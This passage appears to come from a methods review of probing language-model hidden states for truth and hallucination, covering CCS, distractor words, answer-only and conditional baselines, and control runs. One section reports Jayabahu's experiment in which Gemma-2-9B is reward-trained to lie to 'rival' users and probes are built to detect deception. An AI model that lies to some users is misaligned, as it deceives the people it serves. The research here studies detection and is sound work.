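The answer part v_a is gone from both. The pairing part remains in full, including any way the question changes the effect of "Yes" compared with "No". Truth is one possible reason for such a change.

Subtracting the average state for each answer token doesn't replace balancing the labels. Suppose that a right answer adds a vector t to the state and a wrong one subtracts it. If "Yes" is right for 80% of questions, the average "Yes" state contains 0.8t − 0.2t = 0.6t. Subtracting that average removes 0.6t of the factual signal along with the token's contribution. If "Yes" is always right, subtraction removes the whole factual signal. Burns and colleagues balanced their labels, which avoids this problem.

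The method also needs many questions for each token. If "Lima" occurs in only two runs, subtracting their average leaves two vectors that are exact opposites. This can leak information between folds, just as subtracting a question's average can.

After subtraction, CCS trains a linear probe that gives each state a probability of being true. Let p₊ be the probability for the "Yes" run and p₋ the probability for the "No" run. The training loss for one question is

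[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. Two values of 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither value is close to zero. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two values of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is zero both for values of 1 and 0 and for values of 0 and 1, so it can't be used to determine which group of answers is the true one.

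Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer the model scored higher, after correcting for a general preference for one label, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with the labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the subtracted states. It takes the difference between the two runs of each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method scored 70.1%, so most of the performance seems to come from the pairs and the subtraction rather than from the loss.

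They also ran an early version of a held-out-token test. A probe trained on one dataset was often nearly as accurate on another, even when the labels changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". A probe that had only memorized the word "Yes" could not have done this. However, they normalized each dataset separately and, for each test set, chose whichever assignment of "true" and "false" gave the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, this choice raises the expected score of random guessing from 50% to about 52%. More importantly, it would count a probe as successful even if its direction had reversed between datasets.

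### Banana and Shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. Given a property such as whether the question contains the letter z, a probe can output 1 for the "Yes" run and 0 for the "No" run if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

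The proof shows that such a probe exists as a function. A linear probe can compute it only if the hidden states contain the property in a suitable form, and even then training might find a different solution. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and ran experiments to see which property CCS finds in practice.

The main experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset and the language model Chinchilla-70B. Each prompt contained a review, then stated that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative", the two forced answers. After the answer, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the other half. Both runs of a question had the same extra word, so the word was unrelated to the sentiment. They read the model's state at the last token in layer 30 of 80 and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

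With the ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods CCS, principal component analysis (PCA, which uses the direction of greatest variation) and k-means clustering all classified the sentiment well. With the extra words, all three fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its 50 probes identified the random word 100% of the time.

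Subtraction did not prevent this because the effect of the answer depends on the extra word. Let d_B be the average difference between the "positive" and "negative" states when the text ends in "Banana", and d_S the same difference for "Shed". Subtraction removes the average of d_B and d_S from every difference, which leaves an average of (d_B − d_S)/2 for the "Banana" questions and the opposite vector for the "Shed" questions. If d_B and d_S are far enough apart, the clearest contrast in the data is then between the two random words, even though subtraction has removed the average effect of "positive" and "negative".

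The result varied with the data and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the right answers for Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word. T5-FLAN-XXL, which is trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the extra word overall, but some of its CCS probes also learned it.

In a second, less artificial experiment, the prompt included a statement before the forced answer that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The models may represent what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that the probes may only detect whether the forced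 word matches the one in Alice's sentence. In a forced-answer study, a probe could use the same shortcut if the right option appears more often in the question than the wrong one.

These failures apply most directly to methods that learn without labels. The word "Banana" doesn't help a supervised probe if it is equally common among right and wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, which would mean the states still encoded the sentiment. But they measured its accuracy on the training data, so overfitting may have inflated it.

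### Later versions of the method

Later researchers have kept the contrast pairs but tried to control which contrast the probe finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar states and subtracts each group's average. If the groups match "Banana" and "Shed", this removes d_B and d_S separately, and the extra word no longer produces a contrast. The method can't remove a distracting feature that the grouping misses.

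*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the trained probe with an eigenvalue problem, whose solution is a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues roughly indicate how well the dataset isolates a single feature. A set of questions with both a sentiment contrast and a "Banana" contrast should produce two prominent directions, so the experimenter could notice the problem before computing any accuracy.

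Unsupervised methods still tend to find the most prominent feature. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a deliberately impossible task, in which the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. The method failed because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several newer methods on political statements. With a prompt about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except an ensemble of PCA probes agreed more closely with a statement's political leaning than with its correctness.

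In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) use CCS to compare harmful statements with safe ones in 16 models. They check whether the probe's outputs are consistent and do not try to make the probe more accurate. A safe statement and its harmful counterpart each appear once with "Yes" and once with "No", the same arrangement as in the four emergency-number runs.

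One of their two measures, the contradiction index, detects a probe that responds only to the answer token. It multiplies the probabilities for the two "Yes" runs, does the same for the two "No" runs, and adds the products. In one of their examples, a probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No". The index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17. A probe that gives 0.9 to every "Yes" and 0.1 to every "No" would have an index of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

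The other measure, polar consistency, is less suited to this purpose. It is close to zero for the consistent probe and exactly zero for the probe that only reads the token. The exact zero occurs because the formula includes the sign of a difference that is zero for that probe. If random noise made this difference slightly positive or negative, the measure could jump to about 0.64 or −0.64.

Even with all four runs, wording can reveal the label. Some pairs differ only by the word "not". If the sentence with "not" were always the safe one, a probe could succeed by detecting "not" together with "Yes", without any information about harm. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse only in models that had consistently separated safe from harmful statements, which suggests that those models responded to the negation itself and not just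 to an extra token. In a study of factual answers, experimenters can avoid the problem by negating equal numbers of true and false statements, so that neither "not" nor its combination with "Yes" predicts the label.

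## Testing whether the answer's wording is enough

Counting how often each answer is right works for "drive" and "walk", but not for answers like Marín's, which are a sentence or two long. Hardly any sentence occurs twice in a dataset, so counting can't reveal a pattern, even though the right answers may be longer, more cautious or more formal than the wrong ones.

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found such patterns in a dataset they were building to test hallucination detectors. Hallucinations are statements that the facts or the given sources don't support. In one class of hallucination, the answer offers an action that no available tool can carry out, such as booking a table. In the raw data, 99% of these answers ended with "Would you like...". Two other classes differed from correct answers in length, since answers with unsupported additions were longer and answers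 with omissions were shorter. A classifier could therefore have recognised all three classes without comparing the answers with their sources.

### Adding the inputs one at a time

An answer-only baseline measures how far such patterns can carry a classifier. The experimenter starts with the text of the answer and adds one input at a time:

| What the classifier receives | What a rise in the score can come from |
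|---|---|
| Text of the answer | length, style and vocabulary |
| Hidden states of a model that reads only the answer | the same, and what the model knows about the answer as a statement |
| Hidden states after the question and the answer | also how well the answer fits the question |
| Hidden states after the source passage, the question and the answer | also whether the passage supports the answer |

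All the classifiers need the same rows and folds, or their scores could differ because of the split. Each also needs to be trained separately, because a probe trained on states that follow a question may fail on states without one only because they differ from its training data.

A logistic regression on word counts is a reasonable first classifier for the text. TF-IDF, a common variant of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in many answers. The baseline should be the best score that text alone can reach, so length, short word sequences and sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a whole sentence) are also worth trying.

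Classifiers that use only the text often do well. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that agree with users too readily, a TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual responses from Gemma-3-12B and 0.88 on those from Llama-3.1-8B. Across factual and opinion responses, the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama. An average can also hide differences between categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers at recognising the kinds of step in a model's written reasoning. The probes did better overall for all three models, but the text classifiers did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because the phrases in those steps are so stereotyped.

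A probe that succeeds on the answer alone may still be detecting factual knowledge. "High-yield bonds carry significant default risk" is a complete statement, and a model can represent it as true without being given the question. In a study of factual knowledge, the text classifier is therefore the better test of a shortcut. But in a study of whether a passage supports an answer, high accuracy without the passage means that the probe can succeed without the comparison it is supposed to detect.

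The comparison also needs a question-only baseline unless the data consist of matched pairs. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that some of the reported success in detecting hallucinations comes from the question alone, and that this part doesn't generalize to new subjects.

### An answer-only audit

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura ran such a comparison on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages found by a search. They fed models finished answers (teacher forcing) and trained classifiers on the hidden states and logit-lens scores. The models read either the answer alone, the question and the answer, or the question, the passage and the answer.

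One of their test sets contained wrong answers written by Gemini-2.5-flash, a language model given the question, the passage and the right answer. Classifying from the answer alone gave nearly the same result as using the full input, probably because the right and wrong answers came from different sources and a classifier could detect Gemini's style. Having the same model rewrite the right answers could reduce this difference.

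On PHANTOM, a set of financial questions about long documents, a probe given the full input reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.97. If a detector flags every answer that scores above a cutoff, precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. A lower cutoff raises recall and usually reduces precision. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

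Random scores give a precision equal to the share of hallucinations in the data at any cutoff, so the chance level of AUPRC is that share rather than a fixed 0.5. In one test in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, chance is 0.143 with seven equally common labels and 0.200 with five.

Magata and Shimomura attribute 80.6% of PHANTOM's above-baseline signal to the answer alone. With A for the answer-only AUPRC, F for the full input and b for the chance level, the natural formula is

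share = (A − b) / (F − b)

If half of the answers are hallucinations, b is 0.50 and the full input scores 0.47 above chance. The answer alone then scores 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.379 above chance, so A is about 0.88. If only a fifth are hallucinations, the same 0.806 share gives an A of about 0.82.

The answer-only probe shows how much a classifier can achieve without the passage, but the percentage doesn't measure how much the full-input probe relies on the answer's wording. That probe may rely on the passage even for answers whose wording would have been enough. The apparent contribution of the question and passage also depends on the scale. With b at 0.50, adding them raises the AUPRC from 0.88 to 0.97. This increase is only a fifth of the full-input probe's gain over chance, but it removes three quarters of the answer-only probe's shortfall from a perfect score. Magata and Shimomura describe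 PHANTOM as a mixed case, which is consistent with both calculations.

On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of short answers written by people, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question gave modest but consistent gains. This fits the idea that the generator's style revealed the label in the Gemini set, although the two sets also differ in length and subject.

Two controls, shuffling the labels and hashing the answers, tested for faults in the procedure. Shuffling the labels should reduce a probe's accuracy to chance unless information leaks between training and test data. Hashing turns each answer into a meaningless string, so a probe that still succeeded would be using something other than the answer, such as the way the files were prepared. Magata and Shimomura conclude from both controls that the signal lies in the natural sequence of answer tokens. That sequence carries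 both style and factual content, and hashing removes both, so this control can't show which one the probe used.

### When a text score matches a probe

A 2026 comparison goes further, attributing much of the reported progress in hallucination detection to the way benchmarks supply their answers. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets, though only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22 methods. The main evidence is a text-similarity score, which measures how closely an answer resembles the reference answer without using hidden states. A method counts as a possible artifact if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above that of the text-similarity score.

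The table gives the AUROC of the similarity score and of two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One probe reads the last token at a single layer, and the other reads the changes between several layers. In the comparison, the first four datasets count as teacher-forced and the last two as "live generation".

| Dataset | Text similarity | Last-token probe | Layer-change probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
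| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The right baseline for testing whether the answer's wording is enough is a text classifier that receives only the answer. The similarity score is unsuitable because it uses the reference answer, which a probe doesn't. In the four emergency-number runs, the answer token alone doesn't help classify the answers, but comparing each answer with the reference still gives an AUROC of 1.

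On the legal dataset, text similarity reaches 0.89 while both probes are at chance, so a high text score is also little evidence of what a probe uses. On HaluEval, the layer-change probe comes close to the similarity score, but two methods can rank answers equally well and still make mistakes on different ones.

A second run gives better evidence of an artifact on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own answers, the layer-change probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. But a model's own mistakes differ from planted ones in more than wording, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much the probe relied on wording.

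The 0.05 rule is not applied consistently either. One method is labeled an artifact even though it scores 1.00 on MedHallu, 0.29 above the similarity score. The layer-change probe scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in a later table.

### Answers that the model only read

HaluBench and RAGTruth are used as the clean cases in this comparison, but HaluBench has a higher similarity score than MedHallu or TruthfulQA, so it isn't cleaner by that measure. For RAGTruth, the reported limit of detection is an AUROC of 0.57, and the stated conclusion is that hidden states carry only a small signal when there is no answer text to exploit. But one of the comparison's own methods, based on the variance of the hidden states, scores 0.78 on RAGTruth.

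The label "live generation" doesn't fit RAGTruth well. The dataset includes nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Those annotations would not apply to new responses from the 12 tested models, so the tested models most likely read answers that other models had written, as they did in the teacher-forced datasets.

Other probes have scored higher on RAGTruth, so the low scores aren't a property of the dataset. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes on models that read the RAGTruth responses without generating any text. Probes on four such models reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Probes in *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for the same task, reached 0.880 on RAGTruth's question answering, 0.853 on its data-to-text and 0.828 on its summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the hidden states over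 the whole response and trained on 15,090 responses. In the comparison of 22 methods, the RAGTruth training set appears to have had only 400 examples, and one of the two probes read only the last token. Either difference could explain the gap.

These higher scores also need a text baseline. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.712 on the question-answering part, though it is close to chance on the other two parts. Knowing which generator wrote a response also helps predict whether it contains hallucinations. In the test data, 34.9% of the responses contain hallucinations, but the rate is about 10% for two of the six generators. If each generator supplies the same number of responses, the rate for the other four must average about 47%. A classifier based only on recognising the style of the two more reliable generators would then reach an AUROC of about 0.68.

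Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether the probe depends on having seen a generator in training. Leaving one generator out of the training data lowered the probe's score by about 0.02 at most. The drop should have been larger if the probe had mainly learned to recognise the six generators.

### Measuring what the hidden states add

Subtracting a text classifier's score from a probe's score is a poor measure of what the hidden states add. Suppose the text classifier and the probe each label 80% of the answers correctly, so the difference is zero. A classifier that receives both signals still has an AUROC of 0.80 if the probe detects only the same wording, but about 0.90 if the probe and the text classifier make their errors independently.

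Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a test that separates these cases. They train one classifier on the baseline features and another on the baseline features joined to the hidden state, and subtract the first score from the second:

gain = score(text + hidden state) − score(text)

The score then measures only what the hidden state adds to the text features, with no penalty for lacking information they already provide. Hewitt and colleagues applied this test to parts of speech, using the word's identity as the baseline. In the language model RoBERTa, simply subtracting the baseline's score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional test showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades.

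A result in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* illustrates the difference, using correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems (680 answers to 170 problems). Length and the model's confidence in its tokens gave an AUROC of 0.731, hidden states gave 0.745, and both together gave 0.797. Hidden states alone scored only 0.014 higher than length and confidence, but the conditional gain from adding them to length and confidence was 0.066, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.112. The interval comes from resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

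The example is better as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a finding. To keep the answer out of the probe's input, the experiment cut each text at the final-answer line or where the reference number first appeared. The reference number therefore affected both the label and how much text the probe received. The baseline also used no words as input. In a later test on logic questions, a language model fine-tuned on the same text predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

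A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a text classifier with unlimited ability could recompute them and would gain nothing from being given them. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information as the readable version but is of little use to a simple classifier. A gain from adding the hidden states therefore shows only that the model has made accessible something that this particular text classifier could not extract.

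In a study of factual knowledge, the text baseline should capture the answer's style but little factual information. Word counts and short phrases from the answer fit this fairly well. A fine-tuned language model is unsuitable because it may encode the facts, so even if it performed as well as the probe, that wouldn't show that the probe relies on wording.

Overfitting can hide a real gain, since the combined classifier receives a few text features alongside thousands of numbers from the hidden state. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had an AUROC 0.087 to 0.202 higher on training data than on test data. Reducing each state to 512 components shrank the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013. Another precaution is to summarise the text in a single feature, the text classifier's predicted probability. That probability has to come from a classifier that did not train on the same answer, or the feature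 will look more reliable in training than it is in testing.

Rathmayr and colleagues also come close to the conditional test. They averaged their probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained to find unsupported passages. LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864, the best probe 0.894, and the average of the two 0.924. So the probe contributes something that LettuceDetect misses. But averaging two imperfect detectors often helps even when both use only text. Averaging LettuceDetect with a second text classifier would show how much of the 0.060 gain over LettuceDetect alone is due to this effect.

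### Comparing answers that read alike

Experimenters can also control for the text by scoring the probe only within groups of similar answers, most simply answers of similar length. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched supported and unsupported answers within ranges of word count. A classifier based on length then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 in eight combinations of model and dataset. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the answer's tokens, still reached 0.81 to 0.91.

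Length therefore did not explain the result, but a difference in wording might. The unsupported answers had been deliberately edited, for example by changing a name or date, which can make them read awkwardly. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where the hallucinations occurred naturally, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584, and a score combining it with three other features averaged 0.643. Ansari and Agrahari take this as confirming that the edits had not produced their main result. However, 0.643 is lower than the 0.712 that Rathmayr and colleagues found for length alone on the same part of the dataset, and Ansari and Agrahari matched answers for length only in their own data.

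The same approach works for wording in general. An experimenter can group the answers into narrow bands by the text classifier's held-out score and compute the probe's AUROC within each band. If the probe only repeats the text classifier, its AUROC should be near chance in every band. The method needs a lot of data, because bands at either end will contain few examples of one of the labels.

Another option is to collect cases where the wording points to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This rules out the shortcuts those classifiers can learn, but not subtler ones.

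The strictest match uses each answer twice, once with each label. Ivanov and colleagues did this to remove the length pattern from their dataset. They kept each overlong answer word for word and extended the tool output until it supported every claim. For answers that were too short, they trimmed the request and tool output until nothing was missing from the answer. The same text is then a hallucination in one row and correct in the other, so an answer-only classifier can't separate the two rows.

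This extends the four emergency-number runs to answers of any length, but now the tool output, rather than the answer, may reveal the label. A language model edited the tool outputs, making the extended ones longer and the trimmed ones shorter than the originals. A classifier that receives only the request and the tool output might detect these changes. As with the answers, the remedy is to train that classifier and report its score, or to edit the contexts so that each one also occurs with both labels.

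## Running random tokens, neutral questions and shuffled labels

Text baselines measure how well a classifier can perform without the language model. A control run repeats the experiment with one part changed, and each kind of control can rule out a different explanation for the probe's score.

| Control run | What stays the same | What changes | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | question and trained probe | the forced answer is an unrelated word | the probe only recognises particular answer words |
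| Neutral question | forced answers and trained probe | neither answer is right any more | the answers or the format alone produce the score |
| Recoded symbols | question and possible answers | which symbol stands for which answer | the probe only recognises the symbol |
| Control task | hidden states and type of probe | each word gets a fixed random label | the probe is flexible enough to memorise words |
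| Shuffled labels | hidden states and training procedure | labels no longer depend on the answers | leakage between training and test data, or luck |

### A third forced token

Suppose a probe separates right from wrong forced answers. The experimenter then runs each question a third time with an unrelated word as the answer, such as "gravel" after "In the US, dial:", and scores the new state without retraining the probe. The expected score depends on what the probe tracks.

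| The probe tracks | 911 | 999 | "gravel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | right | wrong | wrong, about as strongly as 999 |
| Particular tokens | right | wrong | near the middle, on average |
| Surprise | right | wrong | wrong, more strongly than 999 |

A probe that tracks tokens learns to contrast 911 with 999, and an unrelated word such as "gravel" should not resemble one more than the other. A single word may still do so by chance, so the experimenter should average the scores of many words. Each word should be a single token, like the real answers, and about as common as they are.

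If "gravel" scores on the "wrong" side, that rules out the token explanation but can't distinguish a truth probe from a surprise probe, because "gravel" is both false and improbable. Only the gap between its score and the score for 999 can distinguish them. Suppose the model gives 911, 999 and "gravel" log-probabilities of −1, −4 and −13, and a surprise probe adds 2.5 to each, for scores of 1.5, −1.5 and −10.5. A truth probe with the same scores for the two numbers would give "gravel" about −1.5.

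Experimenters should compare these scores before converting them into probabilities. If a probe already gives 999 a 0.1% probability of being right, a much lower score for "gravel" would hardly show after the conversion.

Even a much lower score for "gravel" doesn't prove that the probe measures surprise. The model may be more certain that "gravel" is not an emergency number than that 999 is the wrong one, and a truth probe could reflect this. The state after "gravel" is also unlike anything in the training data, and a linear probe can give such states large scores for no meaningful reason. Adding an arbitrary number such as 347 gives a series of increasingly implausible wrong answers (999, 347, "gravel"), but false answers that the model finds likely make a stricter test.

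The random token would also help to interpret Marín's commitment ratio, κ, which fell to 0.08 after a wrong answer. He plans to run this experiment next. If copying caused the fall, the effect should disappear when the appended word is neither of the two answers. κ would then depend only on the model's preference p, and the earlier estimates of p for LLaMA-2 13B, −0.6 to −0.1, correspond to a κ of 0.35 to 0.48. If the model instead lowers the right answer's score after any false answer, κ should be much lower than 0.35 after "gravel" too.

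*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a related experiment that measured what models wrote, not their hidden states. Starting a model's answer with the right first token raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. Starting it with a random token from the vocabulary lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, with a drop in all 48 combinations of 16 models and three sets of questions. The loss ranged from 7.3 points for Gemma-3 270M, whose accuracy was already low, to 38.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

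Appending a random token is not the same as appending nothing, because the token can disrupt what the model does next. Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary probably exaggerates this disruption, because most of the vocabulary is rare words and word fragments.

### Neutral questions and neutral prompts

A neutral question keeps the same forced answers but makes neither more correct than the other. For example, an experimenter can force 911 and 999 after "Write any number:" and score both states with the probe trained on emergency numbers. A truth probe should not rank one above the other. A token probe should still give a higher score to the number that was correct more often in its training data. A plausibility probe should give a higher score to the number to which the model assigns a higher probability in the new context.

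The neutral-question version compares scores and needs no labels. Accuracy is harder to interpret because someone has to decide which answer counts as "right". If the text supplies the answer, as in "The card says 911. Copy the number:", a probe can succeed by detecting whether the answer matches the text. If the right answer is chosen by coin toss, accuracy should be 50% even for a probe that only recognises tokens.

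Neutral questions also need the same answers, length and format as the factual ones. Otherwise a probe may fail on them only because they lack a shortcut that the factual questions contain, such as a cautious right answer.

The sample also has to be large enough. Marín used 52 neutral questions, on which the two runs diverged about 80% as much as on factual ones. Two runs per question make 104 runs. If these were independent, chance accuracy would have a standard error of 0.05, so an accuracy of 0.58 would be compatible with guessing. If both runs of a question tend to be right or wrong together, the standard error could be as high as 0.07.

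*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements inside a prompt that asks whether they are correct. For simple facts, the two kinds of probe had weight vectors, or truth directions, nearly at right angles to each other. To test whether any extra text would have this effect, the paper also replaces the question with neutral text, either "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence."

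In most layers, these prompts also produced directions quite different from those for plain statements, but the difference was smaller than with a question about correctness. Transfer between tasks was similar to that for plain statements. Extra text therefore accounts for part of the change in direction, but not for the change in transfer.

The same comparison had another possible confound. The plain statements end in a full stop and the prompts end in "Answer:", so the probes read their states at different tokens. Replacing the colon with a full stop hardly changed the prompts' direction, especially in the later layers, where the truth directions emerge. Removing the word "Answer" changed it much more. The direction then closely matched the one for plain statements, even though the prompts still contained the question about correctness.

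The concern about forced answers remains despite this result. The colon or full stop was the same for true and false statements, so it couldn't reveal the label, whereas answers such as 911 and 999 can.

### Recoded symbols and empty answers

If a symbol's meaning changes between trials, a probe can't succeed just by recognising the symbol. Jayabahu uses this method in a game where a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and each trial uses a new pair with a new assignment. On one trial, for example, L may stand for 0 and K for 1.

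The probe reads the state at the end of the prompt, before any answer. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to rivals on every evaluation trial. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the secret bit on new rival trials with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006, because the true value and the prescribed answer are the same for allies and opposite for rivals. The first probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

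Recoding doesn't rule out a model's preference for a value, only for a letter. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on the same task, learned to give every rival the same value. Both passed Jayabahu's check for a fixed letter because the letter for that value kept changing. They appeared to lie about half the time only because their fixed answer matched the secret bit the other half of the time.

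The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may also have read a retained copy of it. When a Gemma-2-9B model instead had to compute the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying from the prompt.

In a forced-answer study, the prompt could define K as 911 and L as 999, with a new code for each question. If each letter is correct half the time, the letter alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. But a probe might then fail because the model couldn't apply the code, even if it had learned the correct number.

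Jayabahu also forced answers that stated no value at all. Before each answer, an instruction told the model either to be honest or to deceive. Probes of this kind are candidates for lie detection, but they learn which instruction was present. Two labels are therefore possible, "the instruction was deceptive" and "the answer is a lie". If each instruction appears equally often, the labels agree at a rate of

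½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the share of lies under each instruction, counting only trials on which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If the model always obeys, the rate is 1, which is another case of perfect aliasing.

None of the answers stated a value, so none was a lie, but the probes still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when training and test data shared trials. When Jayabahu held out whole trials and wordings, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95. These probes also had fewer training rows (1,260 instead of 2,100), so shared trials may not explain the whole drop.

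The label for lying never varies here, so no AUROC can be computed for it. Both values of d are zero, so the agreement rate is 0.5, which is misleading because that value would normally suggest unrelated labels. An experimenter should therefore report how many answers have each label along with the rate.

An empty answer is useful whenever right and wrong runs differ in something besides the answer, such as a system prompt. If the probe still separates the runs when the same uninformative sentence replaces the answer in both, the answer isn't needed to tell them apart.

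### The same answer after a different text

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares identical answers at different points in a conversation. Models answered short questions, then answered again after a follow-up message. Tran trained a probe on the hidden states of the first answers to predict whether they were correct, then applied it unchanged to the second answers.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 questions from the TriviaQA dataset wrongly both at first and after the user asked again. The probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct still rose by 0.383 on average. It rose by 0.397 for the 67 answers that the model repeated unchanged and by 0.318 for the 14 that changed. The truth and wording of the repeated answers stayed the same, so they can't explain the rise.

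The second answer follows a conversation that already contains the first, so its hidden states are different. Repetition also tends to make an answer more likely, but this may not explain the rise in the probe's score. The change in the score was only weakly related to the change in the answer's likelihood, with rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27. Tran describes the probe as tracking whether the model keeps its answer, but doesn't claim that keeping the answer causes the rise.

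Using the same answer tokens in a forced-answer study therefore isn't enough to make scores comparable, because differences in the preceding text between conditions can shift the score even when the answer's truth and wording stay fixed.

Tran also kept the user's answer fixed and varied the message around it. Across 200 questions, stating the correct answer turned 57 wrong answers into right ones. Adding that the model had been wrong increased this to 65. Telling the model it was wrong without giving an answer corrected only 12 and turned 71 right answers into wrong ones. These are changes in what the model wrote, but they show that the answer word can have a large effect apart from the accompanying claim.

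### Control tasks and the capacity of a probe

A flexible probe can score well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

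Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A high value means the probe learns the real task much better than it learns random labels. The table gives the results in percent, and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
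| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is weak evidence that it finds more linguistic information, because it is also far better at memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and units during training, did not solve this problem, but a smaller hidden layer helped. On a second task, predicting grammatical links between words, the probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

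Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its small advantage in accuracy.

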